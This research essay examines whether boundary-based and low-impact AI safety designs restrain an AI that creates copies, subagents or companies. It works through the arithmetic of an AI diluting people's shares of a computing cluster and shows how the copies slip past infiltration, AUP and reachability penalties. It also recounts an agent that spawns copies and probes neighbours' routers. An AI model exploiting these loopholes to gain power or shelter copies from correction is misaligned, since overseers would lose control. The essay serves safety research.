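# Counting the creation of new agents as a constrained act in boundary-based and low-impact AI designs

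## Why creating an agent can fall outside safety constraints

AI safety researchers have proposed designs that would keep a powerful AI system harmless even if nobody manages to give it good values. In one family of designs, the AI must not force or bypass a boundary, the interface that separates the inside of a person or other agent from its surroundings. In another, the AI is penalized for changing the world too much. Both were motivated by concern about damage to what already exists. But an AI can also create new agents by copying itself, training another system or setting up a company. Even if each new agent follows the same rules as its creator, together they may end up with most of the computing power, money or votes.

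Here, an agent is a system that chooses actions towards goals, such as a person, an AI system or an organization. A created agent is one that exists because another agent, its creator, made, copied, founded or started it. An agent need not be conscious or have moral standing.

### What the two designs promise

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from innocent-sounding goals, such as filtering the spam in one account or curing one person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue them roughly as intended, but a very powerful one might filter spam by shutting down the internet, or remove the cancer by killing the patient. Designers usually respond by adding safety clauses to the goal, and adding more as the AI grows more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein instead keep the goal simple and subtract a penalty that grows with the AI's impact, which they define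 relative to a world where the AI was never turned on. Their AI would kill a few cancer cells or make a few more paperclips, and otherwise change little.

The standard small example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase on the way. The paper proposes, as one remedy, giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, so that designers don't have to list in advance everything it should leave undisturbed. But it is hard to say what counts as impact. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this work, reports that researchers still have trouble defining the idea, let alone implementing it.

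The boundary approach needs no overall measure of change. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the approach with a bacterium that survives only while its membrane holds, a nation that is sovereign only while its borders hold, and a mind that stays intact only while it can keep manipulation out. An AI can respect the bacterium's membrane without knowing what, if anything, the bacterium wants, which is an advantage over designs that must first learn everyone's preferences. The post describes the approach as "bare minimum safety" and doesn't claim that things outside the boundary will go well.

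Respecting boundaries provides only a bare minimum of safety, as the discussion under the post shows. Someone asks whether destroying all your food sources without touching your body would violate your boundary. One reply says it almost surely would not, so a boundary-based AI would also need a few positive goals, such as providing clean water and food. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) agrees that boundaries will not cover all of safety. He wants them to formalize injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy.

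A person can lose a great deal while her boundary stays intact. Creating a new agent is a difficult case of this because the creator need not destroy or take anything.

### A shared computing cluster

Suppose a computing cluster divides its capacity equally among its registered users, who are 100 people and one AI. The AI makes *n* copies of itself and registers each of them properly. The cluster now has 101 + *n* users, and the people's joint share of it is

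100 / (101 + *n*).

| Copies | Registered users | The people's joint share | One person's share | Share of the AI and its copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 99% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 99 | 200 | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 899 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |

The AI has not touched anyone's account, data or body. Widening the boundary to include property, as one commenter on the LessWrong post suggests for the food case, would not obviously help. Each user has a claim to an equal share and still gets exactly that, even though there are now more shares.

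Whether a low-impact AI would be penalized for making the copies depends on what its designer measures and how. If the designer compares the people's final share with their share in the baseline, and penalizes the first AI for the whole difference, the 899 copies will count as a very large impact. Other methods that sound reasonable miss it. One is to limit the impact of each single act. The first copy lowers the people's joint share by 0.97 of a percentage point, the ninety-ninth by 0.25 and the last by 0.01. Because each copy lowers the share by less than the one before, a limit that allows the first copy allows them all. Another method is to give every copy its own penalty, based on a comparison with a world in which all the other copies exist but that one was never started. By this measure, each of the 899 has lowered the people's share by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

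Armstrong and Levinstein recognized the general problem. Their list of known issues with their approach includes the risk that a series of low-impact AIs will have a large impact together, although none of them does alone. They also use this effect in a thought experiment. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an incoming asteroid. Each has a low impact on the assumption that the other is switched off, because the laser misses without both coordinates. Both are in fact on, so the laser deflects the asteroid.

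For the unwanted version, they suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what those others produce. They call this a patch for one issue and acknowledge that they have no proof that others won't arise. The patch fits the case of Alice and Bob better than that of the cluster. Indifference could remove an AI's reason to coordinate with its copies, and perhaps its reason to make them, but the copies in the cluster have nothing to coordinate. Once they have accounts, division produces the result regardless of what anyone intended.

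The example depends on one assumption, that the cluster allocates capacity per user. If users had to bid money for computing time, 899 copies with no money would get none. If the copies ran as extra processes under the AI's own account, they would only split the AI's 1%. Whether the copying wrongs anybody is a separate question that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Many things besides computing time are allocated per head. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider basic income and votes. If fast-copying digital minds had as good a claim to a basic income as people do, they could soon exhaust the money available, and an equal stipend would have to fall below what a human needs to live. If they also had equal votes, they could become an enormous majority and take control of the tax and property system. Shulman and Bostrom stress that human interests could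 suffer "even if we postulate that no deontological violations would occur", meaning even if nobody breached a duty such as the duty not to steal. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

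Their argument depends on the copies having moral claims at least as strong as a person's, which many readers will doubt. The cluster case doesn't depend on this. Its copies would dilute everyone else's share even if they had no experiences, because the allocation rule requires only that they have accounts.

### Creators, instances and four kinds of creation

It is often unclear who created a software agent. A developer trains a model, a deployer puts it to work, and the running AI may then start further agents. Bostrom and Shulman use "creators" for both an AI's original developer and whoever causes a particular instance to exist. An instance is one running process of an AI model, and many instances can share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. In the cluster, the spawning AI is the creator of the copies. The developer made the copying possible, and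 whoever gave the AI its account may have made it easy, but neither performed the act. In the agent software OpenClaw, helpers can start helpers of their own down to a fifth level by default, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, so an agent's immediate creator may itself have been started only seconds earlier.

The acts of creation differ too, and a rule that suits one kind may be absurd for another.

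The commonest kind is the short-lived helper process. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes subagents in its developer documentation as "separate agent instances that your main agent can spawn", and OpenAI's *Subagents* defines one as a delegated agent that its coding tool, Codex, starts for a specific task. The word has a slightly wider meaning in work on impact measures, where a subagent is a created agent that carries out its creator's purposes, whether or not the creator still controls it. A helper in the cluster would matter little. It would normally run under the AI's own account, and even a registered helper would give its share back when it finished. (A creator that replaced each helper as it expired would keep the share for good, though.)

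Helpers can still have lasting effects. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that offers to speed up a slow internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, and a group of small, cheap agents probes nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the house because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. By then the small AI agents no longer exist, and none of the remaining systems accepts responsibility.

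A persistent copy keeps running. It starts with its creator's weights and perhaps its memory, then accumulates its own history. The cluster's copies are persistent. A modest everyday version already exists in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which has a command that copies a whole working session into a new one that runs alongside the first.

A newly trained successor has its own weights. It may be more capable than its creator and may have different goals, so the assumption that it will keep its creator's rules needs checking. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar case, in which an AI writes the code for a subagent and builds its own concept of low impact into it. A concept that fits perfectly in the conditions where the AI formed it could permit a nuclear war outside them, and they know of no easy way to tell such concepts from sound ones.

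Last, an agent can found an organization. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the "A-corp", that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. They intend it to resolve the confusion in their story, since every act of an A-corp would be traceable to a human owner. But founding organizations can also make the number of registered agents very different from the number of running systems. If the cluster accepted companies as users, one AI could found 899 of them and manage them all from a single instance, reducing the people's share to 10% without copying itself.

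### An ordinary act and four ways to count it

The simplest rule would forbid an AI to create agents at all, but AI coding tools already do so routinely. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a weblog about AI tools, noted in March that coding agents now widely support subagents, and listed seven products that do. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes runs of dozens to hundreds of agents, and a setting in which Claude decides for itself when a task warrants one. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives as its main example the programmer Jarred Sumner's translation of the software project Bun from one programming language to another, in which hundreds of agents working in parallel produced roughly 750,000 lines of code in eleven days. A ban would rule all of this out, though nearly all of it has a negligible effect on the balance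 of power. Outside software, people found companies and clubs every day, and most legal systems encourage them to.

A usable rule must therefore allow the code reviewers but still count the 899 accounts. There are four main candidates. A population penalty grows with the number of agents an AI adds to the world, and may count a brief helper for less than a lasting copy. Attribution holds a creator wholly or partly responsible for the effects of what its agents do, so the first AI in the cluster would be responsible for the capacity its copies use. Bloc treatment gives all agents with one creator a single budget, share or vote between them, so the AI and its 899 copies would have to divide 1% of the cluster. The fourth restricts the act of creation itself, for instance by requiring approval before a new agent starts or by making the new agent inherit its creator's limits.

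Shulman and Bostrom reach versions of most of these by asking what people would do if they could reproduce as software does. They expect that if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden debris into a reactor, societies would soon ration reproductive permits or require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the constitution might require them to share a single vote with their duplicates.

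## What boundary frameworks say about bringing a new agent into being

In the cluster example, a boundary has so far meant a person's body, data and account. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a mathematical definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), and davidad adopted it for his safety plan. This definition lets us work out whether making a copy crosses anyone's boundary.

### Inside, boundary and environment

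Critch divides a complete description of the world at one moment into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of a living system, which for a person includes her organs and thoughts. The passive boundary, P, is the layer she perceives through, such as her eyes and ears, and the outside world mostly controls it. The active boundary, A, is the layer she acts through, such as her hands and voice, and she mostly controls it. The rest of the world is the environment, E. A living system must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going, as a person does when she eats or steps out of the way of a car.

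The boundary has to screen off the inside from the outside. Statisticians call such a screen a Markov blanket. Once you know the state of the blanket, knowing the state of the world beyond it doesn't help you predict what happens inside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) gives the example of a light that shines into your eyes, which then send signals to your brain. Suppose the light is a lamp that switches on or off at random every second. If your brain responds only to your eyes, then your eyes are the Markov blanket, and anyone who knows what they register can ignore the lamp when predicting your brain's next state. If a surgeon then blindfolds you and runs a wire from the lamp directly into your brain, a complete record of what your eyes register no longer predicts your brain's response, and checking the lamp supplies one extra bit of information each second.

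Critch calls this kind of leak infiltration and measures it as

Infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

The term I is conditional mutual information, here the number of bits that the environment reveals about the person's next internal state and action to someone who already knows her present internal state, actions and perceptions. Agg combines the values of I from different moments, for instance by averaging them. In the lamp example, infiltration is zero with working eyes and one bit with the wire. Real boundaries always leak a little, so Critch requires only an approximate separation. Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket.

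Some boundary crossings are harmless. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision process keeps running and leads Bailey to open its membrane, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it.

The definition deliberately leaves out preferences. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, treats boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". An outside observer can often find a boundary by counting bits of shared information, whereas preferences are subjective and can be observed only indirectly, through behavior. He expects this to make boundaries useful in bargaining, because parties who want different things can still agree on where the boundaries are. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, likewise says it is a misunderstanding to think of boundaries as just preferences.

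The separation between boundaries and preferences may not be as clean as hoped. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* points out that a cell usually lets a virus in, much as it lets in nutrients, so it is hard to call only the virus a violation without mentioning what the cell would prefer.

### Why davidad wants a checkable property

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad proposes that people build a formal model of the world with AI help and write down the conditions that any acceptable plan must meet. A powerful AI would then search for plans, and a separate program would check a proof that the chosen plan meets the conditions with high probability, so nobody would have to trust the AI that proposed the plan.

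Davidad wants proofs because testing covers too little. In *Safeguarded AI*, written under his own name, Dalrymple (2024) argues that an AI that passes a finite set of test questions may still behave dangerously when users prompt it in other ways. A proof can cover every situation in the model, but only if the safety condition is stated mathematically. Infiltration already has a formula, while human values have no agreed mathematical form, and davidad considers people's informal ways of judging outcomes buggy and inconsistent.

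Davidad's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is a conjecture that people can find a set of understandable features of the world's future that, if all kept near zero, make existential safety highly probable. He said he was optimistic in large part because of recent work on boundaries by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. His plan grew into a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme shifted its focus in 2026 to verification tools and cybersecurity, and davidad is now its technical advisor.

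### The cluster, one boundary at a time

Take one of the 100 people in the cluster, Ana, and follow what happens when the AI makes its first copy.

1. Before the copying, Ana has 1/101 of the capacity. Her thoughts belong to V, what she sees on her screen reaches her through P, and her typing belongs to A. The AI, the other accounts and the scheduler that divides up the capacity are all in E.
2. The AI starts a copy and registers it. Only E changes.
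3. The scheduler divides by 102 instead of 101, and Ana's share falls from 0.99% to 0.98%. This too is a change in E.
4. Her next job finishes slightly later than usual. She learns this by looking at the screen, so the effect reaches her through P.
5. She decides to submit a smaller job tomorrow. V and A have now changed, but anyone who knew what she was thinking and what she saw could have predicted the change equally well without knowing about the copy.

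The copying therefore adds no infiltration. The same steps apply to the other 99 people and to every later copy, so the added infiltration is zero for each of the 89,900 pairs of a person and a copy. If low infiltration were the only condition in davidad's scheme, a plan to make all 899 copies would pass, and the proof would be correct.

Drawing Ana's boundary more widely to include her account would not distinguish the AI's copies from new colleagues. Critch treats accounts as having boundaries, and his example of a crossing is moving money out of one company and into another without permission. The AI moves nothing out of Ana's account. If her quota is part of the account, the scheduler sets it, so it belongs to the passive boundary, where outside influence is supposed to arrive. If a designer put the quota in V instead, any change the scheduler made to it would count as infiltration, including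 the change made when a new colleague joined the cluster. One more person lowers Ana's share by exactly as much as the first copy does, and the formula has no term for who the newcomer is or who brought it there.

davidad's working definition in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* leaves more room for argument. He says that an act pierces a person's boundary if it makes a simplified model of her, in which nothing bypasses the boundary, predict worse than a model that allows influences to bypass it. He says that enclosing someone's house in concrete while she is inside would probably count, because a typical person can walk to the nearby streets and she no longer can. Destroying her food supply would not count, and diluting Ana's share of a computer looks much more like that. One might still argue that a typical user of the cluster can run a job of a certain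 size and that Ana, after 899 copies, can't. But to count dilution, the model would need a figure for how much capacity a person normally commands, and someone would have to supply it because the definition of a Markov blanket doesn't.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch says a living system survives only if its environment stays "sufficiently hospitable", which is how he defines having a niche. This condition might cover the case in which copies claim so much of a basic income that people can't afford food, but it wouldn't cover the cluster case, because Ana can live well on a tenth of a percent.

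A persistent copy that takes in information, acts and keeps itself running could meet Critch's definition of a living system. If the designer protects the boundaries of AIs as well as people, the AI could create 899 such copies freely, but nobody would be allowed to shut them down without their agreement, because that would violate their boundaries.

### What proponents concede

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin suggests that clean water, clean air and a manageably small set of other things would need to be specified separately, and davidad agrees that boundaries won't cover all of safety. A commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries*, another post in Lakin's series, objects that somebody could empty the local supermarkets, or wipe out humanity by blocking out the sun, without doing anything to people's boundaries. Lakin replies that blocking the sun might be a violation,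 and that emptying the supermarkets probably violates the farmer's boundary. The argument about the farmer depends on ownership, so it doesn't help in the cluster.

A slower example appears under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Someone replies that this would be theft if the AI had promised to support people. That seems right, but the wrong is then breaking the promise, and the AI in the cluster never promised not to create other agents.

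The objection most relevant to creating agents comes from a commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. In the commenter's example, Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he creates minds of a kind Steve would care about, hurts them, and never tells Steve. Nothing reaches Steve by any channel, so infiltration of his boundary is zero wherever the designer draws it. Unlike Ana, who at least notices that her jobs run slowly, Steve notices nothing. Many people will think the created minds have been wronged more than Steve has.

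### Adding shared resources to what is protected

The copies affect Ana through a shared resource, so an obvious fix is to protect her access to it. Davidad proposes something close to this in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*. His "night watchman" is an AI that guarantees its citizens, who may include AIs, a baseline of security and does nothing more. Its score depends on the worst-off citizen, counting both violated boundaries and any shortfall from a baseline of natural resources.

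The effect on the cluster depends on the level of the baseline and on who gets it. Suppose it is half a percent of capacity. If copies are citizens too, the cluster can support 200 users, so the AI may make at most 99 copies. If only people are citizens, the cluster could reserve half its capacity for them and let any number of copies divide the rest. In both cases the people's joint share can drop from 99% to 50% without affecting the score, because nobody falls below the baseline. A higher baseline would prevent this. Davidad elsewhere suggests guaranteeing everyone enough for at least their previous standard of living, which in the cluster might mean the original 0.99%. The AI then couldn't make any copies, but the cluster couldn't admit another person on equal terms either.

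The repair brings preferences back in when someone writes the list. For air and water, facts about the human body more or less determine how much is enough. Critch uses a similar standard when he defines "enough" as what a living system needs to keep functioning. But no such fact settles how much computing time, money or voting power a person should have. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* observes that property rights and the sovereignty of communities already vary with culture, law and custom, and that someone has to choose among the possible boundaries by preference. The programme davidad founded now treats this as a research problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann asks how the people affected by a specification can deliberate over it, and how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

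This is still much easier than teaching an AI what each person wants. A public body could settle the list once and revise it occasionally, and the checker would still have a formula. But the formula would lose the objectivity that Critch claims for boundaries, because an observer couldn't discover the baseline by measuring flows of information.

### Drawing the new agent inside its creator's boundary

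A designer could instead treat a created agent as part of its creator until it becomes independent. In the cluster, the AI and its 899 copies would then count as one user, as they would under bloc treatment.

How these frameworks treat a new agent depends on when it becomes independent of its creator. Critch's formalism suggests a test that doesn't refer to preferences. A created agent is inside its creator as long as the outside world can influence it only through the creator's boundary. A helper that gets its task from its creator and reports only to its creator would count as inside, but a persistent copy with its own account would stop counting as inside as soon as it received a message from somebody else. In the cluster, that might take a minute, after which there would be 1,000 users again.

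Another test would be similarity. Critch says that identical twins who are bound to make the same choice should count as a single organism for that choice. Copies that share weights resemble such twins at first, but they diverge as they accumulate different histories. How far they must diverge before they count as separate is part of the larger problem of counting agents.

There is also a technical difficulty, because Critch divides the world into the same four parts at every moment, which leaves no place for an agent that starts to exist partway through. The comments on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* include a milder version of the problem, in which a grasshopper's blanket consists of different matter each time it jumps. One commenter thinks a more general kind of Markov blanket could follow a moving object, but admits he doesn't have a full answer. It would presumably be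 harder to follow an object that splits in two.

Human development doesn't provide a natural cutoff. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asks whether a child has full boundaries at 10, 15 or 20. Legal systems answer such questions by choosing an age, and a designer could do the same for copies by treating them as independent after a year, or when their creator can no longer switch them off. That would keep individual preferences out of the calculation, but the cutoff would be a convention.

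Putting copies inside the creator's boundary may also shelter them from human intervention. In its summary of davidad's plan, *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* says that an AI constrained to respect boundaries probably couldn't be used to stop people dying of cancer, because a cancer grows inside the person's own Markov blanket. By the same logic, the first AI's boundary would protect 899 copies growing inside it. People could inspect or stop them only if the AI opened its boundary to human correction, which is how Critch describes a corrigible system. The repair therefore also needs corrigibility, and designers turned to boundaries partly because corrigibility was so hard to specify.

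### Making creation an act that needs consent

The remaining repair is to list creating a new agent as something an AI may not do without permission. This is probably the easiest repair to check, because a plan either starts a new agent or it doesn't, and a program can look for that step without calculating anyone's share of anything.

Boundary theory already needs some account of consent. In the exchange with Lakin, davidad gives the example of a surgeon removing a tumor. A crude boundary-protecting AI would stop the knife from piercing the skin even though the patient had agreed to the operation. To handle such cases, davidad would like "boundary protocols" that specify when a crossing is acceptable, an idea he credits to Critch, but he doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics. Bailey and Alex suggest a possible criterion, that a crossing is acceptable if it results from the decision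 process of the agent whose boundary is crossed.

In the cases of the patient and Bailey, it is obvious whom to ask. The copying crosses nobody's boundary, so the theory doesn't identify anyone whose permission the AI needs. A designer might require permission from all 100 users, but then any one of them could veto a helper that runs for ten seconds. If a majority is enough, as many as 49 users can lose capacity without agreeing to it. The designer might ask only those whom the new agent would significantly affect, but people will disagree about what counts as significant, depending on what they care about. Nobody can ask the copy, because it has no decision process until it exists.

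Requiring consent gives effect to people's preferences, but the AI only has to ask people and respect their answers, not infer what they want, so this repair keeps much of the practical advantage of boundaries. It works only if the answers are people's own. Davidad calls advertising and manipulation "a weak point" of the boundaries concept, because ordinary persuasion comes in through the eyes and ears like any other information. An AI that wanted 899 copies could argue for them very effectively, and if it used familiar methods of persuasion, its arguments might not count as infiltration either.

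## How impact measures score the creation of an agent

Impact measures score changes in the environment, which infiltration does not measure, so they seem better suited to the case of the copies in the cluster. How well they handle that case depends on which two worlds they compare and which differences they count.

### Reward minus a weighted penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's objective as

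U = u − μR.

Here u scores how well the AI does its task, R scores its impact, and μ sets how much the impact matters. The design puts an upper limit on u, chosen so that the AI can get close to it without much difficulty. Without such a limit, the AI could accept a huge penalty in exchange for a huge gain on its task.

The penalty's weight can be set to allow some changes and prevent others. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that would break a vase to save a few steps with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both kinds of damage are irreversible. With a suitable weight, the penalty exceeds the benefit of saving a few steps but not the reward for the omelette. A suitable weight might likewise allow a helper that a task needs and prevent copies that would only speed it up a little.

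Nobody knows the suitable value of the weight μ in advance. A designer could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might take the AI straight past useful behavior into dangerous behavior. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans list the weight as one of three things a designer must choose, along with the baseline and the measure of deviation from it (*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, 2021).

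### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the AI started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and the AI only has to walk to a certain square. Once the customer eats the dish, nobody can bring it back, so the AI would incur a penalty for a change it didn't cause. To avoid the penalty, it takes the dish off the belt, which is an example of the interference problem. In the cluster, an AI with this baseline and a penalty for any change in the number of users would have a reason to stop new colleagues from registering.

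Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by using a baseline world in which the AI stays off. To give that world a tiny but real probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that might block it. Krakovna et al. use a similar baseline, in which the AI is running but never does anything. With such a baseline, the AI is not penalized for colleagues who would have joined anyway, but it is penalized for all 899 copies, since none of them would exist in the baseline.

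This baseline causes a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose an AI earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the AI incurs a penalty as long as the vase survives. It therefore has a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Similarly, an AI that earned a reward for registering ten new researchers might delete their accounts afterwards. But people often want an AI to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it afterwards. Deleting copies once a job is finished is a similar case. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline allows desirable offsetting while preventing the undesirable kind.

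*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline called stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The AI is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it later. To include delayed effects, the designer must also simulate the world after the action and the world after doing nothing, assuming the AI does nothing more in either. Without this simulation, the AI could put a vase on the belt without penalty, because by the time the vase broke, the baseline would contain a broken vase too.

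The creator is idle in the simulation, but a copy it has made keeps acting, so a long enough simulation could penalize the creator for what the copy does. A helper that stops by itself would add little to the penalty, but one that waits for its creator to stop it would run indefinitely in the simulation and count as a permanent copy, even if the creator always stops its helpers in practice. Once a copy exists, it is part of the baseline for every later step, so its creator receives no further penalty for it.

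Comparison with inaction is still common, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). It works badly where doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a highway.

### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein's best-known measure describes the world by millions or billions of varied features. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The penalty is

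R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

X is the event that the AI gets turned on, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. V_w is the full list of feature values in a possible world w, and P(V_w | X) is the probability of that list if the AI is on. R is the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any such list.

The copies in the cluster affect the score only if the list includes a suitable feature, such as the people's joint share of capacity. Total electricity use would not work, because a busy cluster uses the same amount whoever is running the jobs. Armstrong and Levinstein also advise leaving out features too directly connected with the AI being on, such as its own power consumption, and the number of its copies arguably belongs with these. A designer also can't choose features by physical size. *Low impact agency* repeats Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance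 the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years, which would displace far more mass than killing everyone.

Even with the right feature, the formula can measure the size of an impact poorly. Suppose the designer rounds the people's share to whole percentage points, the AI's account exists whether or not anyone turns the AI on, and nothing else is uncertain. The share is 99% in the baseline and 98% after one copy, so R is 1, its maximum. R is still 1 after 899 copies, so the first copy incurs the whole penalty and the other 898 add nothing to it. With billions of unpredictable features, R is instead too small. Any exact list of their values has only a minute probability with or without the AI, so R stays minute unless the AI makes the future unusually predictable. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could work.

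*Low impact agency* restates the idea in a way that avoids this, as the expected size of the largest change in any feature:

D = E[max_i |φ_i(s) − φ_i(s′)|],

where φ_i(s) is the value of feature i in the actual state s, s′ is the baseline state, and E is the average over what might happen. If the people's share changes more than any other feature, one copy scores 0.0097 and 899 copies score 0.89. The measure now registers the loss, but at a discount for quantity. Making 899 copies costs only about 92 times as much as making one, so an AI that gains equally from each copy might find one not worth the penalty and 899 well worth it. The upper limit on u matters here, because the people's share can't fall by more than 99 points while the gains from more copies might keep growing.

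### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure lost options. They first define how easily the AI can get from state x to state y:

Reach(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N].

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y under that policy, and γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes slower routes count for less. A state the AI is already in scores 1, and a state it can never reach scores 0. The penalty is

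d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(Reach(s′; y) − Reach(s; y), 0),

where s is the current state, s′ the baseline state, S the set of all states and |S| their number. The sum runs over every state y. The formula averages how much harder each state has become to reach, and ignores states that have become easier to reach. A simpler measure, based only on whether the AI could get back to the baseline, had given the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

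Suppose the AI in the cluster can delete all its copies with one command. It can then restore the original 101 users and reach any state it could have reached before, with one extra step. If γ is 0.996, a value that Turner and colleagues used, no term in the sum exceeds 0.004. The people have lost nine tenths of their share, but the penalty is close to zero because the measure depends on what the AI can bring about. The AI can still reach a state in which Ana has her 0.99% back, although Ana cannot reach it herself.

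The score rises if the copies are hard to remove. If each copy needs its own command to remove it, the AI is 899 steps from the original state, and the reachability of that state falls from 1 to about 0.03. If the AI can't remove them at all, every state with fewer users becomes unreachable. Relative reachability thus penalizes copies that have escaped their creator's control much more than obedient ones.

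### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues generalized this from reaching states to achieving goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals besides the real task, each expressed as a reward function. For auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the AI could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The formulas are

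PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step, R is the reward for the real task, and λ is the weight. Dividing by SCALE turns the penalty into a proportion of what the AI could have achieved anyway.

The vertical bars mean that AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an AI that expects its operators to shut it down. Hiding in the factory would make the AI better able to achieve every auxiliary goal, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize hiding.

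Relative reachability and AUP are indexical measures, because they depend on what the particular agent could reach or achieve. Twenty billion questions depends on the state of the world, regardless of who produced it, so it is not indexical. *Low impact agency* reports Armstrong's 2020 finding that an AI can use subagents to get around an indexical limit on gaining power.

To score the copies under AUP, suppose that the AI's success at every auxiliary goal is proportional to the capacity it controls, and that the designer calculates each value as if the AI would make no more copies.

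| How the AI makes 899 copies | Capacity it commands | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, and it controls them | from 0.99% to 90% | 89.9 |
| One at a time, and it controls them | from 0.99% to 90% | 5.0 in total |
| All at once, and it doesn't control them | from 0.99% to 0.1% | 0.9 |
| As above, but they give it back the capacity it lost | stays at 0.99% | 0 |

The people's share falls to 10% or slightly less in every row. Copying one at a time incurs a smaller penalty because SCALE grows with the AI's power. The first copy nearly doubles the capacity the AI commands, but the last adds only about a hundredth of a percent. When the AI doesn't control the copies, AUP measures only the fall in the AI's own share, which shrinks like everybody else's. With Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67, the penalty is 0.6, less than the reward of 1 their test agents received for finishing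 a task.

The original definition is even more lenient, because it doesn't assume that the AI will make no further copies. An AI that does nothing now could still copy itself at the next step, so its baseline already includes nearly all the power the copies would bring. Turner and colleagues describe the same flaw in an example where an AI has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. The penalty for disabling it at the first step is 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 if γ is 0.996. Simulating a period of inaction solves this for the off-switch, because the chance to disable it passes. It would help much less in a cluster that accepts new accounts every day, because the AI could still copy itself after that period.

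These measures date from 2017 to 2020, and researchers first tested them in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided interference and offsetting when combined with the stepwise baseline. Turner and colleagues found, surprisingly, that randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behavior, with five sufficing in one test. Their agents could only move in four directions or stay still, so the experiments couldn't show what an agent would do if it could make another. Larger designs have since included attainable utility preservation (AUP). For example, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of it as one of five ranked objectives.

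### Calibrating the penalty during use

Side effects are a practical problem for current AI agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. But AUP is hard to apply to such agents because nobody can calculate the best attainable result for dozens of auxiliary goals in a real office, and choosing λ is still a problem.

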